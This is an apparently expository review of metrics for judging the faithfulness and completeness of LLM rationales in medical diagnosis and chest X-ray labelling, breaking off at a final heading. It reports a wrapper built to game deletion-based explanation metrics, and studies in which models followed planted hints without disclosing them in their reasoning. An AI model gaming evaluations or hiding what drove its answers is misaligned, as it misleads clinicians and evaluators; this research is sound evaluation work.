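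Qwen-QwQ, a preview version of QwQ-32B, is a clear case of a model that gains recall through verbosity. When the models had all the test results they needed for a diagnosis, only 71% of its steps were effective, compared with 97% of DeepSeek-R1's. It still had the highest completeness of the open models, at 80%, and Qiu and colleagues attribute this to its wordiness. Its factuality was 84%, so roughly six in ten of its steps both added something and were correct. Recall alone would have made it look like the best open model. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking reached 83% completeness with 98% factuality, so verbosity wasn't the only way to a high score.

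Models could score well on reasoning without making good decisions. On treatment planning, most models scored above 95% for factuality and Qwen-QwQ scored 78% for completeness, but the best model's plans matched the reference only 31% of the time. Some of the plans that didn't match may have been reasonable alternatives, because many illnesses can be treated in more than one way.

Efficiency would be a poor measure for the chest X-ray task. Wei and colleagues ask for rationales based on phrases from the report, but a sentence such as "the report describes a right chest tube" would count as restating the input, so the rationale a radiologist could check most easily would score close to zero.

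### The scores side by side

| Score | What it is a share of | What it compares against | What lowers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning recall (labels) | true diseases | radiologists' labels | omitted diseases |
| Reasoning comprehensiveness | predicted diseases | the model's own labels | unmentioned predictions |
| Case-report reasoning recall | doctors' reasons | case reports, through o4-mini | omitted reasons |
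| RadRScore completeness | reference observations | chains GPT-4o made from reports | omitted observations |
| RadRScore factuality | the model's observations | the radiologist's report | false findings |
| RadRScore effectiveness | the model's observations | chains GPT-4o made from reports | false or unneeded observations |
| MedR-Bench completeness | reference steps | case-report discussions, through GPT-4o | omitted steps |
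| MedR-Bench factuality | effective steps | web pages | false steps |
| MedR-Bench efficiency | all the model's steps | GPT-4o's sorting of the steps | repetition, restatement, irrelevance |

### Newer models and benchmarks

The models in these studies date from early 2025 or before. Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, have since applied case-report reasoning recall to GPT-5.0 and to their own model, which they trained on decision rules extracted from clinical guidelines. The less accurate model had the higher recall:

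| Model | Recall | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| MedGuideX-9B | 62.8% | 41.4% |
| GPT-5.0 | 50.8% | 55.0% |

This is further evidence against treating recall as a proxy for accuracy. It doesn't show that GPT-5.0 reasons worse, because the judge can only score the reasons a model writes out. A model that briefly justifies a correct diagnosis will have low recall, regardless of how much reasoning it did before answering.

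Shen and colleagues also had two physicians compare the models' rationales on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without telling them which model wrote each rationale. Excluding ties, the physicians preferred MedGuideX-9B for completeness 92% of the time, for faithfulness to the case 85%, for validity 79% and for clarity 52%. The published percentages are consistent with 36 wins out of 39 for completeness but 17 out of 20 for faithfulness, which would mean that about half of the 40 comparisons on faithfulness were ties. The physicians' judgments on completeness agree with the recall scores, which is some evidence that recall measures something doctors notice. However, the sample is small, and the length of the rationales may also have influenced the physicians.

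*M3CoTBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical images, scores errors as well as omissions. Its judge marks each step of the model's reasoning as a match with the reference, wrong, or background, and a separate prompt calculates recall. Each step must support the correct answer or be neutral towards it, so a fluent argument for the wrong disease counts against the model.

### What reference reasons cost

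Comparing the model's reasons with the clinician's can expose faults that a list of labels can't. In the first section's example, the model explained a real pleural effusion by citing an enlarged heart, which the report had ruled out. Reasoning recall gives full credit for the effusion, but a metric based on the radiologist's evidence, a direct statement that there is an effusion, would give none.

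But such references take much more work. Physicians spent 10 to 20 minutes per case checking the reasons that an LLM had extracted for 100 of the cases in *MedCaseReasoning*. At that rate, just checking the reasons for all 897 test cases would take 150 to 300 hours. The physicians found the reasons faithful to the report and clinically relevant in 93% of the cases they checked.

Published reasons are also incomplete, because doctors write case reports after they know the diagnosis, to teach a lesson, and can leave out whatever seems obvious. The extraction can go wrong too. In one of the paper's sample cases, a rare breast tumour called sebaceous carcinoma, the reference reasons explain how the tumour's cells differ from those of two other cancers, but the patient's details stop before the operation and describe none of those features. A model could recover these reasons only by producing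 a diagnosis that nothing in the case suggests. The researchers acknowledge that some cases like this remain in the test set, so 100% recall may not be achievable.

Even a complete list would record only one doctor's reasoning. Another doctor might recognise the disease from a single characteristic sign without considering alternatives, and would then score badly against a list of alternatives ruled out. The researchers describe their metric as adherence to observed patterns of clinical reasoning, not to a single gold standard. A useful check would be to score other physicians' reasoning on the same cases, but the paper reports no such scores. If those physicians recovered 65% of the published reasons on average, DeepSeek-R1's 64% would be close to their performance.

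One way around the problem is to grade reasoning without a reference for each case. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) adapts a rubric called R-IDEA, which awards up to 10 points:

- 4 for summarising the patient's case coherently;
- 2 for the range and ordering of possible diagnoses;
- 2 for explaining how the findings lead to the diagnosis;
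- 2 for considering alternatives and evidence against the favoured diagnosis.

Any valid line of reasoning can earn these points. The drawback is that the judge, here Claude Opus 4.6, must identify bad arguments without an answer key for the reasoning. It scored 1,008 entries from 17 models, and one of the researchers reviewed a sample of 50.

*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, found no rubric that covered all six dimensions it describes as necessary for reasoning over a patient's records. It recommends building a small instrument rather than another large benchmark, and establishing that the instrument is reliable before making claims about any model.

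Reference reasons would be easier to create for chest X-ray reports than for diagnoses. The radiologist has already interpreted the image, so the evidence for a label is usually a phrase in the report, and there are few other valid ways to justify the label. An annotator who reads the whole report to assign labels could highlight those phrases at the same time. With 50 or 100 reports in each test set, this would add only hours of work. Researchers could then check whether a rationale cites the right evidence as well as the right disease.

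## Deleting the evidence, or keeping only the evidence

A rationale can cite the same evidence as a clinician even though the model based its label on something else in the text. One way to test for this is to change the text and run the model again. DeYoung and colleagues built two of ERASER's scores on this idea in 2019 and called one of them comprehensiveness. Despite the similar name, it is largely different from the reasoning comprehensiveness that Wei and colleagues use.

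### Rerunning the classifier

In ERASER, a rationale is a set of words highlighted in the input. Let m(x) be the model's probability for its predicted label when it reads the full text x, and let r be the highlighted words. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives pleural effusion a probability of 0.90 on a full report. The probability falls to 0.35 when we delete the highlighted words, and to 0.82 when we keep only those words. Comprehensiveness is the first drop, 0.55, and sufficiency is the second, 0.08. Higher comprehensiveness and lower sufficiency are better, so this rationale does well on both.

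The two scores can also disagree. Radiologists often describe a finding in the body of the report and repeat it in the closing summary. If a rationale highlights only the first mention, deleting it might lower the probability only from 0.90 to 0.88, because the second mention remains. Comprehensiveness would be 0.02, although the highlighted words could be sufficient by themselves. The opposite happens if a rationale for cardiomegaly highlights "enlarged" but not "heart". Deleting "enlarged" may sharply lower the probability, but the word alone isn't enough to produce the prediction.

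Both scores also depend on how much text is highlighted. Highlighting the whole report makes sufficiency 0 and leaves the model nothing to read in the comprehensiveness test, so both scores look excellent. For methods that rank words by importance, DeYoung and colleagues therefore delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

They used this version to compare several ways of ranking the words in movie reviews. LIME, which estimates each word's importance by altering the input and observing how the output changes, had a comprehensiveness of 0.187. Attention weights, which come from inside the model, had 0.129, and random rankings had 0.058. But the attention weights agreed better with the words that people had marked as evidence. By these measures, attention weights were more plausible but less faithful than LIME, although LIME has an advantage in comprehensiveness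 because its method resembles the test.

The chest X-ray models list diseases without giving a probability for each, so a researcher would have to estimate the probabilities before applying the test. They could use the probabilities the model assigns to the words of each label, or count how often a label appears in repeated answers. For example, a label that appears in all five answers before deletion and in two of five afterwards would have a comprehensiveness of 0.6. Five answers only allow steps of 0.2, so a serious test would need more.

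### Two scores with one name

Reasoning comprehensiveness only counts mentions, so calculating it never involves rerunning the classifier. ERASER comprehensiveness concerns one label at a time and depends entirely on the rerun. Two invented cases show how far apart they can be:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels | support devices, pleural effusion | pleural effusion, edema, pneumonia |
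| What the rationale quotes | the chest tube and the effusion | only the effusion |
| Reasoning comprehensiveness | 2/2 | 1/3 |
| Label to test | support devices | pleural effusion |
| Probability before and after deleting its evidence | 0.90, then 0.86 | 0.95, then 0.10 |
| ERASER comprehensiveness | 0.04 | 0.85 |

In case A, the rationale gives a reason for every label, but the model would have predicted support devices anyway. In case B, the model did depend on the phrase it quoted, but the rationale leaves two predictions unexplained. A clinician checking labels against the report would prefer the rationale in case A, while someone investigating how the model works would learn more from case B.

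Even a high ERASER score shows only that the words affected the prediction. If a model predicts pneumothorax because a note mentions a chest tube, deleting that mention may remove the prediction, but this doesn't confirm the rationale's claim about why the tube mattered. The model might have linked tubes with pneumothorax only because the two often appear together.

### Inputs unlike real documents

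Deleting words can produce text unlike any the model has encountered. If the rationale for "Heart size is normal" is the word "normal", deleting it leaves "Heart size is", and keeping only the rationale leaves "normal". In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) describe the problem as using a model's behaviour on very different documents to explain its behaviour on real ones. The model's confidence could fall because the deleted words were important, or just because the remaining text was strange.

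Researchers have proposed two repairs. The first deletes the important words from the training and test data, retrains the model, and measures how much worse it does. The second includes randomly masked texts in the training data from the start, so that gaps are no longer unusual. Hsia and colleagues object that a retrained model is not the one that needed explaining. Masked training avoids this problem only if the developer trains the deployed model this way, which a hospital testing a finished model can't do.

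The problem may be milder for radiology reports, which are mostly short, separate statements. Deleting the whole sentence "Small right pleural effusion" leaves a report that a radiologist could have written. Researchers who use the deletion test on chest X-ray labels should probably delete sentences instead of single words.

### Raising the score without changing the explanation

Hsia and colleagues also showed that a model's owner can inflate both ERASER scores while leaving its predictions and explanations on real documents alone. Their method puts a wrapper around the model:

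1. A separate classifier learns to recognise whether an input is an original document, only the highlighted words, or a document with those words missing. In the last two cases, it also guesses which label the highlights were for.
2. If the input is an original document, the wrapper passes it to the model as usual.
3. If the input contains only the highlighted words, the wrapper returns a confidence of 1 for the label.
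4. If the highlighted words are missing, it returns a confidence of 0 for the label.

With a perfect detector, comprehensiveness in the first example would rise from 0.55 to 0.90, and sufficiency would fall from 0.08 to −0.10. These are the best possible values when the model's confidence on the full report is 0.90.

One of their test datasets was Evidence Inference, where the model reads articles about clinical trials and decides whether a treatment increased, decreased or did not significantly affect an outcome. With attention-based highlights, the wrapper raised comprehensiveness from 0.13 to 0.61, while F1 stayed at 58.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. It did this even though the detector was right only 78.6% of the time.

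The published attention and gradient scores for Evidence Inference are identical to those for FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, which suggests a copying error. The movie review scores don't have this problem and show an even larger effect, with comprehensiveness for attention rising from 0.18 to 0.89 while F1 stayed at 92.4. Random highlights with the wrapper scored 0.65 on the reviews, well above the 0.38 for LIME, the best method without it.

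Such a wrapper has to be built deliberately, and its success doesn't make an ordinary model's score meaningless. But a model trained to score well on the test could end up behaving similarly, and a buyer who sees only the scores couldn't tell. Hsia and colleagues conclude that the metrics are unsuitable as benchmarks.

Hsia and colleagues also gamed EVAL-X, a metric designed to detect highlights that merely encode the answer, such as a full stop for every positive review and a comma for every negative one. EVAL-X uses an independent model to predict the correct label from the highlights alone, and treats a drop in accuracy of more than 10 points as a sign of encoding. The researchers took the label their model had already predicted and highlighted the ten words in the review most typical of that label. The independent model was 83.7% accurate, compared with the original 92.5%. Because this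 drop was only 8.8 points, EVAL-X did not detect the encoding.

### When the rationale is not in the report

An LLM's rationale is new text, so the clinical report may contain no matching passage to delete. "The heart is enlarged" might paraphrase one sentence in the report, combine several, or correspond to none. A researcher can delete any phrases that the rationale quotes, but this doesn't test the rest of the rationale.

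*Benchmarking Faithfulness* (Ambsdorf, 2022), a master's thesis on models that answer questions about images, adapted the deletion test to generated explanations. The adapted test estimates which parts of the input most influenced the explanation, then deletes them and measures how far the model's confidence in its answer falls. If the explanation and the answer depend on the same parts, confidence should fall sharply.

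Ambsdorf points out that dependence on the same inputs is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. In one of his examples, two programs each receive a pair of numbers. One program outputs the second number, and the other outputs 1 or −1 depending on whether the second number is zero. Both depend only on the second number, but they do different things with it.

His method would also be hard to apply to the final rationales in the chest X-ray study, because the model that wrote them was given the five earlier rationales instead of the report. The researcher would have to trace each final rationale to those five, then trace each of the five to the report separately.

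### Guessing the label from the rationale

Instead of taking evidence away from the model, one can give the rationale to an observer. A model is simulatable if an observer can predict its output, and a useful rationale should make this easier:

gain in simulatability = accuracy with the input and rationale − accuracy with the input alone

The observer, or simulator, tries to guess the model's label, whether or not that label is correct. Someone who read only the earlier report, which said "no pneumothorax", would assume that the model hadn't predicted pneumothorax. The rationale about doctors inserting chest tubes was a bad medical argument, but it would help the observer predict the model's mistake.

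However, the rationale could simply give away the answer. "The label is pneumothorax" would raise the observer's accuracy without explaining anything. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to correct for this. They first check whether the simulator, a language model called T5, can guess the label from the rationale alone. If it can, the rationale counts as "leaking". They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and take the plain average of the two:

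LAS = (gain for leaking rationales + gain for non-leaking rationales) / 2

Suppose 80 of 100 rationales leak the label and raise the observer's accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 lower it by 5. The overall gain is 19 points, but LAS is only 10.

The correction made a large difference for some models. One model judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another. Its explanations let the simulator guess its label 93.7% of the time, but its LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak the label tended to mislead the simulator. Human explanations scored 4.3 on the same task and 14.7 on commonsense questions. The best model scored 6.7 and 10.3, which Hase and colleagues describe as roughly human level.

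Their study also shows why leakage is hard to avoid. About 85% of the human explanations for the commonsense questions leaked the label, by the simulator's estimate, as did about 97% of those for the sentence task. Hase and colleagues don't consider leaking explanations bad in themselves, and crowdworkers apparently didn't either. Leakage predicted the crowdworkers' quality ratings better than anything else the researchers tested, while LAS did not correlate well with those ratings.

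This makes LAS a poor fit for chest X-ray rationales. If a rationale mentions every predicted disease, a simulator can usually predict the labels from the rationale alone. The few non-leaking rationales would then determine half of the score, and if there were none, LAS would be undefined.

Simulatability is also only indirect evidence of faithfulness. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) note in *FRAME* that it assumes that agreement between rationale and label reveals something about the model's reasoning, and that the simulator reasons similarly to the model. The simulator has to be a different model because the original could predict its own label perfectly from the input, so the rationale couldn't improve its prediction.

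Chan and colleagues then tested the metrics. They required a metric to give its highest score to a rationale that restates the predicted label, to respond to changes in meaning, and to stay stable when the model's accuracy changes. None of the existing metrics met all three requirements, partly because the simulators had already learned a lot from other text, so their accuracy reflected this knowledge as well as the rationale. Simulators without that prior training did much better on the first and third requirements.

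### How much a rationale adds to the label

Chan and colleagues' first requirement points to a disagreement about what these scores are for. A rationale that only restates the label is perfect if the aim is to check that the two agree, but worthless if the aim is to learn why the model chose that label. Two later metrics, REV and RORA, are designed for the second aim.

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, compare each rationale with a vacuous one, a sentence that merely combines the question and its answer. For a question about where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator." They train two evaluators to predict the label, one from the vacuous sentence b and the other from b together with the real rationale r:

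REV = log p(label | r and b) − log p(label | b)

If the probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90, REV is about 0.41 with natural logarithms. A score of 0 means the rationale added no information about the label, and a negative score means it made the label less probable.

In a test with 230 commonsense questions, REV ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human raters, while LAS and a related metric, RQ, did not. RQ is the gain in simulatability computed with the correct label instead of the model's own. LAS and RQ also gave high scores to vacuous sentences.

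REV doesn't test whether the rationale is true or the label correct. Chen and colleagues applied it to the step-by-step reasoning of two models, GPT-3 and LaMDA, which answered 77% and 59% of the questions correctly. LaMDA's average REV was slightly higher, at 0.99 compared with 0.92 for GPT-3. Most rationales supported whatever answer the model gave, so the false argument for pneumothorax could easily get a positive score.

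Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found that leaked labels could still inflate REV. Their own metric tries to make the evaluator ignore the leak, in three steps:

1. A small, simple model learns to predict the label from the rationale alone. The words it relies on most are the suspected leaks, because such a model is likely to learn shortcuts and unlikely to follow an argument.
2. Another model rewrites those words to fit each possible label in turn, leaving the rest of the rationale mostly unchanged. The rewritten copies all keep the original label.
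3. The evaluator trains on all the copies, with a penalty for relying on anything that varies between them.

The score is then the average of

log p(label | input and rationale) − log p(label | input)

on the original, unedited rationales.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse, the human-written rationale is that he is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. The leaky version adds "The answer is True." The scores below are comparable only within a column.

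| Rationale | RORA | REV | LAS | RQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written facts | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Facts plus the answer | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer as one statement | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA scored both sets of useful facts above both empty rationales. With REV, the bare answer scored highest. RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters, but this is weaker evidence for it because RQ produced the same ranking.

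Both metrics suit questions where the explanation has to supply knowledge missing from the input, but a chest X-ray rationale mostly has to point to the report. A rationale that quotes "small right pleural effusion" is easy to check but adds almost no new information, so its REV would probably be close to zero.

RORA could also treat evidence as leakage. The small model would soon learn that "effusion" predicts pleural effusion and "tube" predicts support devices, and would flag both words. The evaluator would then learn to disregard the evidence. Exempting phrases that appear in the report might prevent this, but a rationale could then leak the label by quoting the report, which is what a good rationale does here.

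### RACE and the words a simpler model uses

*Framework for Machine Evaluation of Reasoning Completeness in Large Language Models* (Patil, 2025) presents RACE, which compares an LLM's rationale with the words that influence a logistic regression's predictions, without using deletion or simulators. Logistic regression is a simple classifier that gives every word or two-word phrase a weight for each label, positive if it supports the label and negative if it counts against it, and then adds up the weights.

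For each text, RACE takes the five most influential words or phrases and divides them into supporting and contradicting ones. If F is either group, then:

coverage = (members of F that appear in the rationale) / (members of F)

Support coverage has the same form as reasoning comprehensiveness, with influential words in place of predicted diseases. If the regression's supporting words for an effusion were "effusion", "pleural", "fluid" and "blunting", and the rationale contained only the first two, support coverage would be 2/4.

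Patil tested DeepSeek-R1 on encyclopedia entries, news articles, movie reviews and short online comments labelled by emotion. The table shows average coverage when he matched the dictionary forms of words:

| Dataset | Supporting words, LLM correct | Supporting words, LLM wrong | Contradicting words, LLM correct | Contradicting words, LLM wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia entries | 0.515 | 0.302 | 0.120 | 0.211 |
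| News | 0.534 | 0.472 | 0.154 | 0.247 |
| Movie reviews | 0.227 | 0.196 | 0.156 | 0.172 |
| Emotions | 0.282 | 0.266 | 0.251 | 0.249 |

Patil describes a consistent pattern in which correct predictions come with more supporting words and wrong ones with more contradicting words. The effect is clear for encyclopedia entries and news, small for movie reviews, and not statistically significant for emotions. Patil also reports p-values of about 0.99 next to confidence intervals that exclude zero, so at least one of the two must be wrong or mislabelled.

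He also tried approximate spelling matches, which raised coverage, and took this as a sign that the rationales paraphrase the important words. But approximate matching is a poor test for paraphrase, because it would match "effusions" with "effusion" but not "fluid around the lung" with "pleural effusion".

The regression can show whether a rationale mentions words that usually go with the label in that dataset. This makes RACE an easy way to find rationales that may need checking, such as one for an effusion that contains none of the usual vocabulary. RACE needs only labelled texts to train the regression, without human-written reasons.

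But the regression can't show what the LLM relied on, because it is a different model. For example, the regression might predict an effusion from the word "effusion", while the LLM predicts it from a description of fluid at the base of the lung. A rationale that accurately reported the LLM's reason would then have low coverage. The LLM could also have guessed the label because it was common, then written a rationale containing all the expected words, which would have a coverage of 1. Patil acknowledges that the regression captures only some of the cues an LLM may use, and that matching words don't prove the reasoning is faithful.

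Radiology text would also need different preprocessing before the regression. Patil removes stopwords, very common words that usually carry little meaning, and standard stopword lists include "no" and "not". Removing those words makes "no pneumothorax" identical to "pneumothorax". The regression would then count a denial of the disease as evidence for it, and a rationale that repeated the denial could get a higher RACE score.

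## Tests of whether the stated reason produced the answer

Rerunning the model after a change can also test the rationales that LLMs write. ERASER's version needs highlighted words and a probability, while the tests below need only a written rationale and an answer. Researchers make three main kinds of change:

- They take away a reason, by deleting a step of the model's reasoning or the part of the input that the step cites.
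- They alter a fact in the input, for example by turning "mild" into "severe".
- They plant a hint, such as a note that the answer is B.

One test is to delete a reason and see whether the answer changes, in which case the reason probably mattered. Another is to add a hint. If the hint changes the answer, we know what the influence was and can check whether the rationale mentions it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

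The hint test comes from research on chain-of-thought reasoning, the step-by-step text a model writes before answering. Tapwal and colleagues credit Turpin and colleagues (2023) with showing that LLMs often relied on hidden cues without mentioning them in this text. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) then found that models trained specifically to reason also seldom disclosed the hints that had clearly influenced them.

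Newer models vary a lot in how often their reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed their answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites earlier rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. It tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 multiple-choice questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

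Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MedOmni-45°*, applied the test to medicine, using 1,804 multiple-choice questions, seven models and seven kinds of hint. Some hints appealed to clinical guidelines, and others referred to the model's own earlier answer. Their faithfulness score is the number of questions where the hint changed the answer and the reasoning mentioned the hint, divided by the number of all hinted questions. If hints change 20 answers out of 100, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 15 of those 20, the score is 15%. A model whose answers were never changed by a hint would score 0. Dividing by only the 20 changed answers would measure honesty better, and would give 75%.

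The published results seem more consistent with the second calculation. QwQ-32B scored as high as 84% for faithfulness. Under the formula as written, it would have had to follow the hint at least 84% of the time to get that score, which is hard to reconcile with its better-than-average resistance to hints. GPT-4o scored only 20% to 30%.

### Three commercial models and a wrong hint

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi et al., 2026) tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini Pro 2.5 on 100 questions from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One experiment added a line to each question that gave a wrong option as the correct answer.

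| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 2.5 | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Following the hint can be reasonable, since a user who states the answer may know it. But someone who reads only the explanation would see a medical argument and no sign of the hint. Claude picked the hinted option about 80% of the time whether or not it mentioned the hint. The researchers identified mentions with a keyword search, which could have missed subtle ones, although they found no errors in the sample they checked by hand.

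The researchers also tested a subtler cue by giving the models three solved examples in which the right answer was always option B, then asking a question whose right answer was a different option. The models chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases. None of the explanations mentioned the position, but it had hardly any influence on the answers.

### Blanking out the evidence

Afolabi and colleagues also asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then blanked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked it again. They describe this as removing a reasoning step, although they removed the evidence that the step cited. The answer changed for only 10% of steps with ChatGPT, 12% with Claude and 11% with Gemini.

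The researchers' own example shows why these figures are hard to interpret. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited disease. The researchers blanked out "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says he has been hospitalized several times for bacterial infections. The model could therefore have relied entirely on the infections and still given the same answer.

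*A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* points out that removing one step at a time can't distinguish an unnecessary step from a redundant one. Redundancy is common in practice. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (2025), a study of models that quote evidence for the labels they assign to texts, found that when a model failed to quote key evidence, it was usually because the text contained other evidence for the same thing. Afolabi and colleagues accept that their figures are a lower bound on the steps' influence and suggest removing several steps at once.

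Another of their claims is wrong, or at least misleading. They say that removing steps helped more often than it harmed, and take this as a sign that the explanations were unfaithful. For ChatGPT, removals spoiled 5% of right answers and repaired 31% of wrong ones. But it had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Removing one random step from every question would therefore spoil about 4.6 answers and repair about 2.5. The same calculation gives 9.5 spoiled and 2.0 repaired for Claude, and 8.0 and 2.4 for Gemini. Accuracy fell for all three models, by 2, 8 and 5 points. (The paper's text puts Claude's fall at 1 point, but its table has 8, which fits these rates.)

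Five physicians and ten laypeople in the study also rated the models' answers to 30 posts from an online medical forum, on scales from 1 to 5. Physicians clearly preferred ChatGPT, giving it 4.19 for completeness compared with 2.98 for Gemini. Laypeople found Gemini easier to understand (4.20 against 3.83) and rated the two models about equally trustworthy. The physicians' ratings measure plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, although the researchers describe them as measures of faithfulness.

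### Why correct answers looked less faithful

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, tested six models on 150 MedQA questions and calculated three scores:

- **Explanation Stability Index.** The model answers the same question ten times. Software converts each explanation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the score is the average similarity across all 45 pairs.
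- **Causal Faithfulness Score (CFS).** The model names five clinical concepts behind its answer, and the researchers delete each one from the question in turn. The score is the share of concepts whose deletion changes the answer.
- **Perturbation Stability Score.** GPT-4o-mini rewords the question three times without changing the clinical details. The score is the share of rewordings that leave the answer the same.

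Only CFS tests whether a stated reason produced the answer. A model could get full marks on the other two by giving the same answer and the same false explanation every time.

The paper's worked example is a newborn with a heart defect, a cleft palate and a small jaw, whose mother had taken lithium. GPT-4o-mini predicted a low level of parathyroid hormone. Deleting the facial features or the mother's substance use left the answer unchanged. Deleting the heart defect, "DiGeorge syndrome" or "hypoparathyroidism" changed it, so CFS was 3/5. The last two are conclusions the model drew and aren't findings in the paper's summary of the case, so it isn't clear what the researchers deleted.

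Bolla and colleagues report that only 23.3% of the cited concepts were causally necessary, though their per-model results table implies about 25%. Correct answers averaged a CFS of 0.212, and incorrect ones averaged 0.398. They call this the correctness paradox, and suggest that models can reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalise them in plausible clinical language.

One less worrying explanation is that an easy question may contain several clues that are each enough to identify the answer, so deleting one doesn't change the model's answer. CFS was lower on questions that most of the models got right, which fits this explanation.

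The other explanation is chance. A model that gives different answers across runs will sometimes switch when nothing relevant has changed, and the test would count the switch as an effect of the deleted concept. The paper reports how consistently each model answered the same question, which allows a rough check. If a share c of the runs give the most common answer, two runs chosen at random disagree with a probability between 1 − c and 2(1 − c). The last column gives this range.

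| Model | Accuracy | CFS | Chance that two runs on the unchanged question disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.04–0.08 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.09–0.18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.08–0.16 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.08–0.16 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.17–0.34 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27–0.54 |

For MiniMax, GLM and OpenBioLLM, random variation could account for the whole score. For the other three models, deletion seems to have an effect beyond chance. This assumes that the deletion test used the same random sampling as the repeated runs, which the paper doesn't specify.

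Models' answers probably vary most on the questions they get wrong, so wrong answers would have a higher CFS even if none of the cited concepts mattered. This variation would also explain why the models' consistency was negatively correlated with CFS (−0.466), which Bolla and colleagues treat as a warning against trusting consistent answers. Repeating the unchanged question, or deleting words the model had not cited, would help test this explanation, but the paper reports no such control.

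The paper also warns against trusting agreement between models. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. However, when one model answered the same question repeatedly, the overlap between its lists of concepts averaged only 3% to 13%. Much of the difference between lists may therefore be in wording, such as "cardiac anomalies" in one list and the name of the heart defect in another.

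### Changing the reasoning, and changing the question

The previous two studies altered the question. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, also altered the model's reasoning. They gave four sets of medical questions to 14 models, including LLaMA 3.1-8B, which Wei and colleagues also used.

In one test, researchers cut the reasoning short, deleted a step, replaced a decisive word or made a similar edit, then had the model continue from the altered text. The median change in accuracy was about zero, and 11 of the 14 models stayed within 1.6 percentage points of their original accuracy. One weakness is that the model still had the original question and could have solved it again. But asking for an answer without any reasoning didn't generally reduce accuracy either, and LLaMA was 12.1 percentage points more accurate that way.

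Next, they edited the questions by reversing a negation, changing a severity, or swapping the patient's age or sex. They recorded whether the new reasoning mentioned the changed word and whether the answer changed. In 72.9% of cases, neither happened. For example, when they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness", LLaMA still discussed the acute form in its reasoning and chose the same drug.

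That is clearly bad reasoning, but 72.9% probably overstates how often it occurs. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and for 98.5% they didn't agree that the correct answer had changed, so an unchanged answer was usually acceptable. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug at either age might not mention the patient's age, and the measure would count the omission as a failure. Counting only the cases where the reasoning repeats the *old* fact, as LLaMA's did, would give a more accurate estimate.

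Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer. They treat this as a weaker criticism than unfaithfulness, which also requires the reasoning to misdescribe what did drive the answer. They add that decorative reasoning may still help a reader check the answer.

### What coverage cannot detect

Another invented report reads, "Hazy opacities in both lungs due to edema. The heart is enlarged." The model predicts only edema. The table shows each combination of two possible rationales and two possible causes of the prediction.

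| | Faithful: the sentence about the lungs led to the label | Not faithful: the enlarged heart led to the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Covered.** Rationale: "Both lungs have hazy opacities due to edema." | The rationale names edema and gives the real evidence. Deleting the sentence about the lungs removes the label. | The rationale names edema and gives good evidence that the model didn't use. The label disappears only if we delete the sentence about the heart. |
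| **Not covered.** Rationale: "Both lungs have hazy opacities." | The rationale gives the real evidence but never names edema, so a judge would credit it only to lung opacity. | The rationale neither names edema nor gives the real evidence. |

Reasoning comprehensiveness is 1 in both cells of the top row and 0 in both cells of the bottom row. Reasoning recall is 2/3 in the top row and 1/3 in the bottom row, because the true labels are edema, lung opacity and cardiomegaly. Neither score can differ between the columns, because the rationale text is the same in both. Checking whether the report supports each phrase wouldn't distinguish the columns either, because everything in both rationales is true.

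A rationale that a model writes after the decision, like the merged ones in the chest X-ray study, can easily belong in the top right cell. The merging model must follow the winning list of labels, which works like a hint. To explain its answer honestly, the model would have to mention that edema won the vote, but it is instructed to give medical evidence.

### Does the reader need the cause?

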